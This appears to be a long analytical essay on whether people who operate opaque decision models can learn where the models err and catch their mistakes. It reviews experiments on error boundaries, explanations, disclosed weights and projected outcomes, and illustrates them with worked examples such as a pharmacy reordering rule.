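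The agency also limited its models by splitting large tasks among small ones, which a team leader compared to feeding a dragon "one little biscuit at a time". It ruled out models that keep learning from new cases on their own, and had data scientists and caseworkers review and retrain the models together. These reviews matter because a model can become less suitable as circumstances change. One caseworker recalled a period when many bakeries were committing fraud, and said that looking for bakeries no longer made sense. Caseworkers also made the final decisions. This is a strong safeguard for signatures, because a person can check whether a page is signed without knowing how the network reached its answer.

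One objection to relying on such fences comes from *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which argues that users of an opaque system may be unable to limit its deployment sensibly because they don't know which mistakes could occur or why. The paper is mainly about weapons, but the toy animal fits its argument, since the agency built that part of its fence only after an outsider had found the gap. Still, a fence need not anticipate every mistake, because a filter that admits only paper documents keeps out toy animals, holiday photographs and many other things that nobody had considered. The objection is much stronger for mistakes on cases the fence lets through, such as an ordinary document with an unusual signature, where the agency depends on its caseworkers.

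Caseworkers could also adjust the thresholds of some models or "mute" a model altogether. They muted one model because its output was too poor to use, and the data scientists took it down and retrained it. Muting changes which cases the model handles instead of overriding one result. It also creates a new risk that a colleague who doesn't know the model is muted will take the absence of warnings as a good sign, as the pharmacy technician did.

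Asatiani and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and observation. Their study is good evidence that a public agency can work this way and that its staff accept it, but without error counts from before and after, it does not show how many mistakes the fences prevented.

### Can operators learn where a model errs?

Whatever limits are set on where a model is used, some weaknesses remain within them, and operators have to learn these from experience or from someone else. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn them from experience. They call the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and they tested how simple that boundary has to be for people to discover it.

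Online workers played a game in which objects came down an assembly line and an AI called Marvin advised whether each one was defective. Workers could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and neither gained nor lost by pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so to do well they had to learn when Marvin failed from the results they saw after every round.

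Each condition had 25 workers, and on average they improved with practice. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects had more features to track. Learning can be gradual, as it was for one worker when Marvin failed on all small circles. The worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, then slipped on a red one again, and made most of the mistakes before round 45. Until then, the worker knew only some of the cases where Marvin failed and was missing errors in the others.

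Workers also needed a fairly clean boundary. They still improved when Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 percent of the objects inside the boundary, as long as it never failed outside. When it failed on 85 percent inside and 15 percent outside, the proportion choosing the best action stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting advice outside the boundary was now worth only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of 4 cents. But this condition, which had the worst result, is also the most realistic, because real models usually make some errors everywhere.

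Other features of the study also made good results more likely. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn. The remaining workers got prompt feedback, which few operators get. A caseworker who releases a payment may never find out whether the claim was honest.

People who know when a model fails can sometimes prevent the failure, as well as decide when to override the model. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game with AIs that the researchers had altered to fail in particular situations. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this condition chose better when to use the AI, and they could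 also prevent the failure by moving their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. Better players may have been better both at understanding the condition and at using the AI, so the understanding may not fully explain their better choices.

### Telling people where the model errs

Telling people which cases a model handles poorly seems quicker than letting them find out. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tried this with 225 online workers, who detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Within each task, one group worked alone, one had an AI's answers, and one had the answers plus a warning about the kinds of case where the AI was weak. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its errors exactly. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of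 5 cases of one weak kind and 1 of 5 of another.

The warnings appeared on exactly the right cases, but they made no significant difference to accuracy in five of the six weak groups. The exception was a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the warning removed that disadvantage. Overall, people with the AI and the warnings did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but they did not do significantly better than people who had the AI without warnings.

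A likely reason is that knowing an answer is doubtful does not give people a better one. People working alone identified only 56 percent of the reviews correctly, barely more than chance. Those who got the warning could have reversed the AI's answer, because each review was either real or fake. If the AI is right 20 percent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. People evidently did not do this often enough to improve their results. In the satellite task, people were already about 90 percent accurate and had little need of the warning.

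The AI may not need to answer the woodpecker cases at all. Cabrera and colleagues point out that developers often can't fix a known weakness without causing others. But a developer who can describe a weak group precisely enough to show a warning can often send those cases to a person without showing the AI's answer, which would have worked as well as the warning in this experiment.

Mozannar and colleagues used lessons instead of warnings. Their software looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, a person tried an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description of the group, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

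In the traffic-light task, with 50 people in each condition and 20 pictures per person, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2 to 82.6 percent, the best result among these experiments. People alone scored 78.5 percent and the AI alone 79.0. Everyone received the human-AI card, so the gain from the lessons was in addition to any effect of the card. People who had the lessons also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5 percent of cases rather than 16.5. These figures do not separate caught errors from needless overrides, so part of the gain may have come from accepting correct answers more often.

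The same method failed on multiple-choice exam questions, where people worked with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. They scored 75.0 percent without lessons and 74.4 percent with them. Other participants had no lessons but saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question that fell into a known group. They scored 69.8 percent and took about six seconds longer per question. This drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for the number of comparisons), but it gives no reason to expect such recommendations to help.

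Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason and suspected that the measure was partly at fault, since a person may correctly decide not to trust the AI and still be unable to answer an exam question. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each question. After lessons on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when it would fail (p = 0.0009). The test used the same questions before and after the lessons and had no untaught comparison group, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

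The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not fit. Someone who learns a boundary in words has to decide whether each case falls inside it, which is easy for red squares and much harder for exam questions.

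Better models may also have fewer weak spots to teach people about. The same researchers sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by topic and looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, excluding one extreme topic. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. Both models are now old, and two are too few to establish a trend. But if errors become more scattered as models improve, a short list of weak spots will cover a smaller share of them.

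Operators may do better if they can see the conditions that determine whether the model is fit for use. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had 90 people decide whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from a simulated AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Nobody told them that the AI failed in certain weather. Some participants saw only charts of the proposed landing path, while others also saw the weather, the positions of satellites and the angle of entry. Those with the extra information agreed significantly less often with wrong advice (p = 0.0006), though even the best-informed accepted it about 40 percent of the time. The weather was also relevant to the landing, so participants who saw it may have made better decisions without recognising any pattern in the AI's failures.

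When a developer updates a model, what operators have learned about its weak spots can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this as a design problem and proposes that new versions stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more accurate version could make the team's results worse, because it made new errors on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. They recommend choosing updates that add as few of these errors as possible.

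## Structure: knowing what the model uses, how it combines it and what it aims at

Operators who have learned where a model fails often don't know why, so they can't tell whether an update or a new kind of case has changed where it fails. To tell, they need to know something about the model's structure. An organisation can disclose that structure to several degrees, which the invented pharmacy rule illustrates.

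| What staff learn | In the pharmacy | What they could then notice |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Current stock, and demand over the last 28 days | The rule takes no account of a ward that opens on Monday. |
| The rule or weights | Order when stock falls to five days of average demand plus 200 units | A drug that hardly anyone uses still gets a reserve of 200. |
| The objective | Avoid running out while a delivery is on its way | If the supplier starts delivering in two days, five days of stock is too much. |
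| The reasoning in one case | Average demand is 40 a day, so the limit is 400, and stock is 390 | Stock is really 490, because somebody forgot to scan a box. |

In computer science, a global explanation describes the model's whole logic, and a local explanation describes how it reached one decision. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021) expected local explanations to help people judge whether a particular decision is correct. That is reasonable, since the pharmacist with the unscanned box needs today's numbers more than the general formula. But an explanation of one order gives her little idea of what the rule will do with other drugs.

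A list of inputs is useful when it is short, but a learned model may have hundreds of inputs, and the list does not show which of them matter. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables, which its developers had not selected beforehand. The model's weights showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death, which a list of inputs would not have shown. The link makes statistical sense, because families often call a priest when a patient is dying. But if visiting customs changed, the predictions could go wrong, and staff might act too slowly or treat patients unnecessarily.

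A learned model aims at its label, the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict, and neither the inputs nor the weights show what that label is. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists the label's definition among seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, and calls the target "half the story". Suppose developers train a sepsis score on doctors' past diagnoses. The model then learns to predict when a doctor will diagnose sepsis, and it treats patients whose sepsis the doctors missed as healthy. A nurse who knows this has reason to distrust a low score for the kind of patient whose sepsis doctors tend to miss.

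### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The pharmacy staff can read the reordering rule because the rule is the whole model. The same is true of a small linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A neural network is too complicated to read this way, and so is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Developers have to explain such models after the fact. Skraaning and colleagues mention three ways to do this: simplifying the model, estimating how much each input influenced the output, and drawing pictures of it.

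An explanation of this kind can be accurate about one case and still give a false idea of the model. SHAP, a widely used method, changes the inputs of a case, observes how the output changes, and averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Take an invented fraud score that is 0.60 when a claim is new and the claimant has recently moved, and 0.10 in every other case. Starting from 0.10, adding the recent move first changes nothing, while adding it after the new claim raises the score by 0.50. So:

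contribution of the move = (0 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The new claim also gets 0.25, so the caseworker sees two equal bars that, added to the starting 0.10, correctly total 0.60. She might reasonably conclude that a recent move adds 0.25 to any claim, and expect an old claim from someone who has just moved to score 0.35, when it would actually score 0.10. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, warn that such explanations only approximate a complex model and may be incomplete, imprecise or misleading.

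An organisation could avoid this problem by using only readable models. Skraaning and colleagues think this could put nuclear power at a disadvantage, because the most capable systems have so far tended to be the hardest to understand, and competing industries may adopt them anyway. However, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones, so it is worth trying a simple model before assuming that the job needs an opaque one.

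Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three depths to which operators might understand the automation in future plants:

- Full comprehension means that operators have a deep functional understanding of how the automation works.
- Attainable comprehension means that they have the means to form a simplified rationale for the decisions of automation that is otherwise opaque.
- Minimal comprehension means that the automation is invisible to them.

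The pharmacy rule allows full comprehension, and pilots of the 737 MAX had minimal comprehension of MCAS. After-the-fact explanations offer attainable comprehension, which is the least developed of the three. Skraaning and colleagues compare it to a translucent box, which gives a useful but limited view of its contents. They found no design method for attainable comprehension, but suggest that designers might learn from how people work with a butler, a horse or a hunting dog.

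They present the simplified rationale as a way for operators to justify the automation's decisions and trust them. But an operator who may have to intervene needs a way to notice when a decision is wrong. With the two equal bars on her screen, the caseworker could easily justify a decision and trust it while misunderstanding the rule.

### Rosemary's problem

The best-known moral argument for disclosing structure predates most of these methods. In *A Covenant with Transparency*, Fleischmann and Wallace (2005) present it through Rosemary, a fictional pension manager borrowed from a 1994 workshop on the ethics of modelling.

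Rosemary has managed pension accounts successfully for ten years and now runs the pension fund of a large car company. A year ago her employer bought an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge to new cases. Each week she enters current economic figures and receives a list of recommended actions. This week every indicator she trusts points to a long fall in the stock market, so she wants to sell shares. The system recommends raising shares to 90 percent of the fund. She checks the figures she entered and gets the same answer. She doesn't understand the system's reasoning, so she can't tell whether its recommendation is better than her own judgment, worse, or the result of a malfunction.

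Fleischmann and Wallace expect her to come out badly whatever she does:

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rosemary follows it | She merely carried out its instructions. | She was incompetent to follow a flawed model. |
| Rosemary goes against it | She cost the fund its gains and may lose her job. | She took a risk and happened to be lucky. |

Their argument has roughly these steps:

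1. Rosemary has to answer for the decision.
2. Someone who has to answer for a decision should have enough information to make it reasonably.
3. A recommendation without its reasoning does not give her enough.
4. If she could see the reasoning, she could judge it.
5. The people who build models are able to show it.
6. Therefore, they ought to.

Fleischmann and Wallace support the first step by pointing out that the pensioners deal with Rosemary's employer, not with the model or its builders, and that the employer leaves the final decision to her. The second step comes from a principle in information ethics that whoever gives information should give enough for a reasonable person to decide. For the fifth step, they propose documentation in plain English, explicit assumptions that people can test, and parts of the model that users can inspect individually.

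The builders' duty would be a "covenant with transparency", added to two that the information scholar Richard Mason had proposed, one that a model be faithful to reality and one that it be faithful to the client's values. Without transparency, the client cannot check either. Rosemary's system might, for example, assign value to extreme risks that she would never take with other people's pensions.

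The third step needs a qualification. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) notes that people who get a recommendation without reasons can still use outside information, such as accuracy figures, and their own expertise. These can take them quite far. Suppose the system is right on 80 percent of such questions and Rosemary on 60 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the system is:

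(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 73 percent

Given those figures, she should usually follow the system, even without seeing any of its reasoning. But she is unlikely to have such figures after one year of weekly recommendations. She also can't tell from an average whether the system is malfunctioning this week, or whether this market resembles the ones in which it did well. So the third step is strongest in unusual conditions, which is also when an operator most needs to decide well.

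The table of outcomes is weaker support than it seems, because it describes an employer who judges people only by results. That employer would still blame a well-informed Rosemary if she went against the system and lost. Seeing the reasoning would protect her only if her employer were willing to consider what she knew at the time.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Fleischmann and Wallace criticise the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, for relying on education, which puts the burden of learning on people who may be neither willing nor able to do a modeller's job. They hold that even non-experts can understand how a transparent model works. Experiments can test whether this understanding helps people judge a model's output.

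### Does seeing the reasoning help people judge it?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of each apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

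In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each new apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because on average its predictions were better than their own.

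The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. The cause of the mistake was visible in the weights, but people who saw them corrected the prediction less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

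Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment, and two further experiments support this. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights practically disappeared. People could apparently use what they knew about the model once they noticed that a case was odd, but having so many numbers on the screen made them less likely to notice.

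This is strong evidence against assuming that people who understand a model will catch its mistakes, but weaker evidence about Rosemary. The participants were laypeople who risked nothing, while she has ten years' experience and formed her own view before she consulted the system. She is most like the participants who estimated the prices first. For such an operator, the order of work may matter as much as the disclosure, and a manager could ask staff to write down their own judgement before opening the model's.

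Matschak and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's sense of responsibility. They had 200 people decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with advice from a random forest. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of each piece of advice. The model was 98 percent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes.

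People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. People who found it more transparent were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but also from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Two tendencies pulled against each other in the harmful switches. Perceived transparency in itself went with fewer of them (a standardised coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these attitudes went with more harmful switches (+0.428 together). The net effect was an increase:

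−0.255 + 0.428 = +0.173

Matschak and colleagues varied only the explanations. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so these figures show which attitudes are correlated but don't prove that one caused another. Still, the result complicates Fleischmann and Wallace's argument. They want to inform Rosemary because she bears the responsibility, but an explanation may make her feel less responsible.

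### Model blindness

An operator needs information that did not come from the model to compare the model's reasoning with her own. Rosemary has some, because she follows the markets herself. Many operators see a situation mainly through a screen that the designers built around the model and that shows the information the model uses.

*Model blindness* (Parmar, Illingworth and Thomas, 2021) describes the danger that a support system built on a model may filter out information relevant to the decision and present information that is not. Users may then overlook what the model leaves out. In the pharmacy, a screen showing only stock and past demand would include everything the reordering rule uses. But staff who used to telephone the wards about their plans might gradually stop, because the screen has no place for the answers. Even a full and accurate account of the rule would not necessarily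 lead them to start calling again, since it would describe only what the rule uses.

Parmar and colleagues distinguish limits on performance that come from the model from those that come from the user's strategy or the context. Better training won't help much when the model is the limit, because even someone who used the screen perfectly would lack the necessary facts. When the limit is the user's strategy, the facts are available but people use them badly.

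The 2021 evidence that model blindness harms performance came from computer simulations. Follow-up research with human participants found little support for the predicted loss, because participants adapted to the model's shortcomings. This is encouraging, but people can adapt only if something reveals that the model is missing a fact. Pharmacy staff would soon learn that the rule ignores ward plans if a drug ran out every time a ward expanded, but would be much less likely to learn it from a shortage that happens once in five years.

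A designer can guard against model blindness by showing relevant facts that the model does not use and labelling them as such. In the simulated Mars landings, participants who saw the weather and other conditions accepted wrong advice less often, which gives some support to showing more of the situation.

### Telling people which factors a ship aid uses

A list of factors is one of the easiest things to disclose, because an instructor can read it out before work begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied such a list with 72 psychology students, who used their own computers to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. An automated aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The ship had to turn in 32 of the 40 scenarios, and Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of those 32. The students knew that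 Caskade was imperfect but not how often it erred.

Caskade gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on three factors: how close the ships would come to each other, how far the ship would depart from its course, and whether the turn broke the collision regulations, which favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. It added the three penalties and recommended the turn with the lower total. For example, with invented numbers:

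left turn: 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.3

right turn: 0.9 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.5

Caskade would recommend turning left, although this breaks the regulations, because it is much safer and more direct. The students learned which three factors Caskade used but not how it scored them. A student who has been taught to turn right may think advice to turn left is a mistake. But if she knows that Caskade takes the regulations into account, she can infer that the other factors outweighed them, even without knowing the scores.

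The students followed 82 percent of correct advice to turn right and 61 percent of correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compared these results with an earlier study of Caskade by Wickens and others, and concluded that the students now followed its advice more often and steered more safely.

This comparison is weak evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign students to hear about the factors, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The aid had also changed, because the earlier version did not consider the regulations. The newer version penalised left turns, so the ones Caskade still recommended may have been more obviously right.

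The baseline is also uncertain. Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier rate of following advice to turn left as 63 percent in one place and 48 percent in another. The new rate of 61 percent is a large improvement if the earlier rate was 48 percent, but no improvement if it was 63 percent. They report a safety gain in the experiment's results but call it unconfirmed in their general discussion, because the distances between the ships were equivalent in the old and new studies.

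To know when to intervene, operators need to tell wrong advice from correct advice. The students accepted 68 percent of Caskade's wrong advice on turns and 72 percent of its correct advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did better than people in the earlier study, who had accepted 85 percent of the wrong advice, but even knowing the factors, they could barely tell good advice from bad. A list of factors can explain why surprising advice might be right, but it gives little help in checking whether the aid has weighed those factors correctly in a particular case.

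In a second experiment, all 56 students learned the three factors, and half also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. The confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice (75 percent with them, 72 percent without) or to safety, possibly because they understated how much Caskade's accuracy varied. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right but showed a confidence of 75 to 80 percent. On the hardest, it was right about 59 percent of the time and showed 65 to 69 percent. Students would have had to recognize that a drop of about ten points in confidence meant a much larger drop in accuracy.

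### Showing weights and rules to engineering students

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues disclosed more, and their comparison was better because each participant worked both with and without the explanations. Their 24 participants were chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, who spent about four and a half hours over two days on a simulated maintenance task. An automated aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. The students then gave their own estimate.

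Each student completed four blocks of twelve trials. In one block they saw only the basic screen. In another they also saw a graph of how heavily the aid had weighted each of five sensor readings, and in a third they saw its decision as an if-then rule. The remaining block showed both. The order of the blocks varied between students, so that practice would not favour one display.

The aid was wrong in eight trials. In four it used readings that the company's stated practice did not allow, and in the other four it gave too much weight to an unreliable reading. Both are faults of structure that a graph of inputs and weights ought to expose, so these trials are a favorable test of whether disclosing structure helps people catch errors.

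The displays had no significant effect on the students' accuracy (p = 0.15), on how often they accepted correct estimates (p = 0.12) or on how often they rejected wrong ones (p = 0.83). Trust, confidence, workload and speed did not change significantly either. The graph of weights alone came closest to helping, as the students' estimates were somewhat more accurate with it than with the basic screen (p = 0.06).

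The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Each student saw only two wrong estimates per block, or 48 per display across the group. The odds of catching an error were 1.43 times as high with the graph of weights as with the basic screen. The reported standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the graph could have noticeably reduced the odds of catching an error or more than tripled them.

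The students also had little need for an explanation, because the basic screen already showed the thresholds and probabilities behind each estimate and the researchers had trained everyone to calculate the answer by hand. A student who did so could reject a wrong estimate without knowing how the aid had gone wrong. Rosemary has no such calculation to use. The experiment therefore shows that explanations may add little for operators who can check the output directly, but leaves open how much they help operators who can't.

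Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also raise the possibility that they simplified the task too much for explanations to be useful. The original model was a random forest with 68 features and thousands of trees, which they reduced to five features per component so that people could do the task in a controlled experiment. A maintenance engineer would work with something closer to the original, where an explanation can add more but is harder to check. In a later talk, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi drew on this experiment and a wider meta-analysis and found little evidence that transparency improves performance in general.

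## Implications: knowing what the model will do in this case and in changed conditions

The pharmacy's reordering formula covers every possible week, but to learn what it implies for this week, somebody has to enter the current numbers and work through the calculation up to the day the delivery arrives. Few people on a busy shift will do that, so the system may have to do the calculation and display the result.

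### When demand doubles

Suppose the wards have used 100 units of a drug a day for months. The rule triggers an order when stock falls to 5 × 100 + 200 = 700 units. The wards use 500 of these during the five days the delivery takes, and the reserve of 200 is left when it arrives.

Demand then doubles to 200 units a day and stays there. After seven days, the 28-day average covers 21 old days and seven new ones:

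average = (21 × 100 + 7 × 200) ÷ 28 = 125

reorder point = 5 × 125 + 200 = 825

At 200 units a day, the wards will need 1,000 units in the five days before a delivery. If the stock reaches 825 on that day, it will run out after about 4.1 days, 0.9 days before the delivery arrives, and the wards will be 175 units short. Staff may not expect this, because the reorder point has gone up and the rule seems to be adapting.

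The rule adapts too slowly. Each further day replaces a day of 100 units in the average with a day of 200, which raises the reorder point by 500 ÷ 28, or about 17.9 units. The reorder point has to rise by 300 to reach 1,000, which takes 300 ÷ 17.9 = 16.8 days. Any order the rule places before day 17 therefore arrives too late.

| Days since demand doubled | 28-day average | Reorder point | When the delivery arrives |
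|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 700 | Shelf empty for 1.5 days |
| 7 | 125 | 825 | Shelf empty for 0.9 days |
| 14 | 150 | 950 | Shelf empty for about 6 hours |
| 17 | 161 | 1,004 | About 4 units left |
| 28 | 200 | 1,200 | 200 units left |

Staff can use this to work out when to override the rule. If they expect the higher demand to last, they should order by hand when stock falls to 1,200, or at the latest 1,000, unless the rule has already ordered. From day 17 the rule prevents a shortage by itself, and an early order only protects the reserve. From day 28 staff should leave the ordering to the rule again.

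The 200 units of reserve, spread over five days, cover a rise of 200 ÷ 5 = 40 units a day. Staff can ignore rises of up to 40 units a day and look closely at larger ones, a rule that is much easier to use on a shift than the formula.

An override can also lead to a duplicate order. Suppose a technician orders by hand at 1,000 units. Less than a day later stock falls to 825, and if the rule counts only what is on the shelf, the system orders again. The technician then has to cancel the second order. The formula refers only to "stock", so a person could memorize it and still not know whether that includes units already on order.

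If demand falls back to 100 after a single week, the seven busy days stay in the average for another three weeks. The reorder point stays at 825 until they start to drop out, although 700 would be enough, and returns to 700 only on day 35. So the rule orders too late during the busy week and too early afterwards. The extra 125 units matter little for a painkiller but could be wasteful for a drug that expires quickly. After four busy weeks, the excess starts at 500 units and takes four more weeks to disappear. Staff who have been ordering early should stop as soon as demand falls, because the rule is already ordering more than enough.

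The right decision on day 7 also depends on whether demand will stay high, which nobody can tell from the formula. If the wards are about to return to 100 units a day, 825 is plenty. The pharmacist therefore needs to telephone the wards as well as know what the rule will do.

### Predicting the model without correcting it

People can work out what a model will do and still fail to notice that it is wrong. This happened in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which appeared in their final form in 2021. People who saw the two-feature model had this formula in front of them:

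price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms had 726 square feet, so the formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which the screen rounded to $1.5 million. The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no true price. They also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,190,000. It had sold for $649,000, according to the figures in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' appendix.

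The first experiment had five groups of about 250 people, one of which had no model. People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while people who saw all eight did worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, but it happened in both experiments that asked people to guess. Showing people a formula helps them predict a model's output if they can do the sum in their heads, but may otherwise make their predictions worse.

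Being able to guess the model's prices did not help people correct them. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the two weights gave an average price of $1.48 million, only $20,000 below the model's. In the second experiment, with prices divided by ten, the average was $146,000, compared with the model's $150,000.

The results for the apartment with two bathrooms are less clear. In both experiments, people who saw the weights ended up further from the true price than people who didn't, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction. People who had any kind of model also did worse on this apartment than people who had none, although they did better on ordinary apartments.

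Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that guessing the model's prediction accurately may have contributed to the harm. Each person's guess stayed on the screen while they chose their own price, and people tend to stay close to a number they can see. Those who knew the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a very high price. Those who didn't know it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and stayed closer to a sensible price.

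In the third experiment, 1,000 new people priced every apartment before seeing the model, so the screen later showed their own first price instead of a guess at the model's. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = change in the person's price ÷ distance from the person's first price to the model's

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one (p = 0.205). Seeing the model's weights also no longer made people significantly worse at correcting its mistakes on the two odd apartments (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847).

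The fourth experiment tested the note about unusual layouts on 800 people and left out the guessing. Without the note, people who saw the weights still corrected the model less than people who didn't see them (p < 0.001). The guesses on the screen therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the crowded display probably contributed. The note also helped people who couldn't see the weights.

The researchers were an exception. They designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They could use the formula to find mistakes because they were looking for them, had plenty of time and didn't have to price an apartment. An organisation could do the same by having staff look for a rule's bad cases in advance and write them down, as with the pharmacy's limit of 40 units a day.

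Later studies have varied the design. Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, had 80 people predict students' grades on a scale from 0 to 20 and revise their predictions after seeing a model's. People made no more use of a readable linear model than of a random forest, with or without explanations. But the linear model was wrong by 4.64 points on average and the forest by 2.90. Participants knew the figure for their own model, so they had good reason to give the linear model less weight.

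Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, made a better comparison, because all 280 participants had the same model. They forecast hourly bicycle rentals, and about half saw graphs of how the model used each feature. The graphs had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model, but letting people adjust its forecasts made them more willing to use it. These two studies support the finding that seeing inside a model doesn't make people follow it more closely. Neither tested whether people correct a model's large mistakes, so the more surprising result still depends on one research group, one kind of task and a few unusual apartments.

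### Projected outcomes, and the mistakes they inherit

Instead of leaving the sum to the operator, a system can display a projected outcome, which is the information at level 3 of the SAT model. The pharmacy's screen might show how many units will be left when the delivery arrives. On day 7 of the doubled demand it would show:

825 − 5 × 125 = 200 units left

The shelf will actually be empty. The projection is wrong because it estimates demand from the same 28-day average as the rule. It would show 200 units every time the rule ordered at its reorder point, however much the wards were using, because the rule sets that point so that 200 units should remain.

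The main objection to projections is that one produced by the model inherits the model's mistakes. It may even make them more convincing, since "200 units left" sounds like a fact about the shelf. People who supervise uninhabited vehicles have worked with projections in several experiments, but a small study of loans tests this objection more directly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 people decided whether to lend money to twelve applicants. An AI's recommendations were right for eight applicants and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the profit or loss the AI projected for each choice, and a third saw how much weight the AI gave to each feature.

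| | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.0% | about 66–67% |
| With projected profit or loss | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| With feature weights | 62.5% | about 66–67% |

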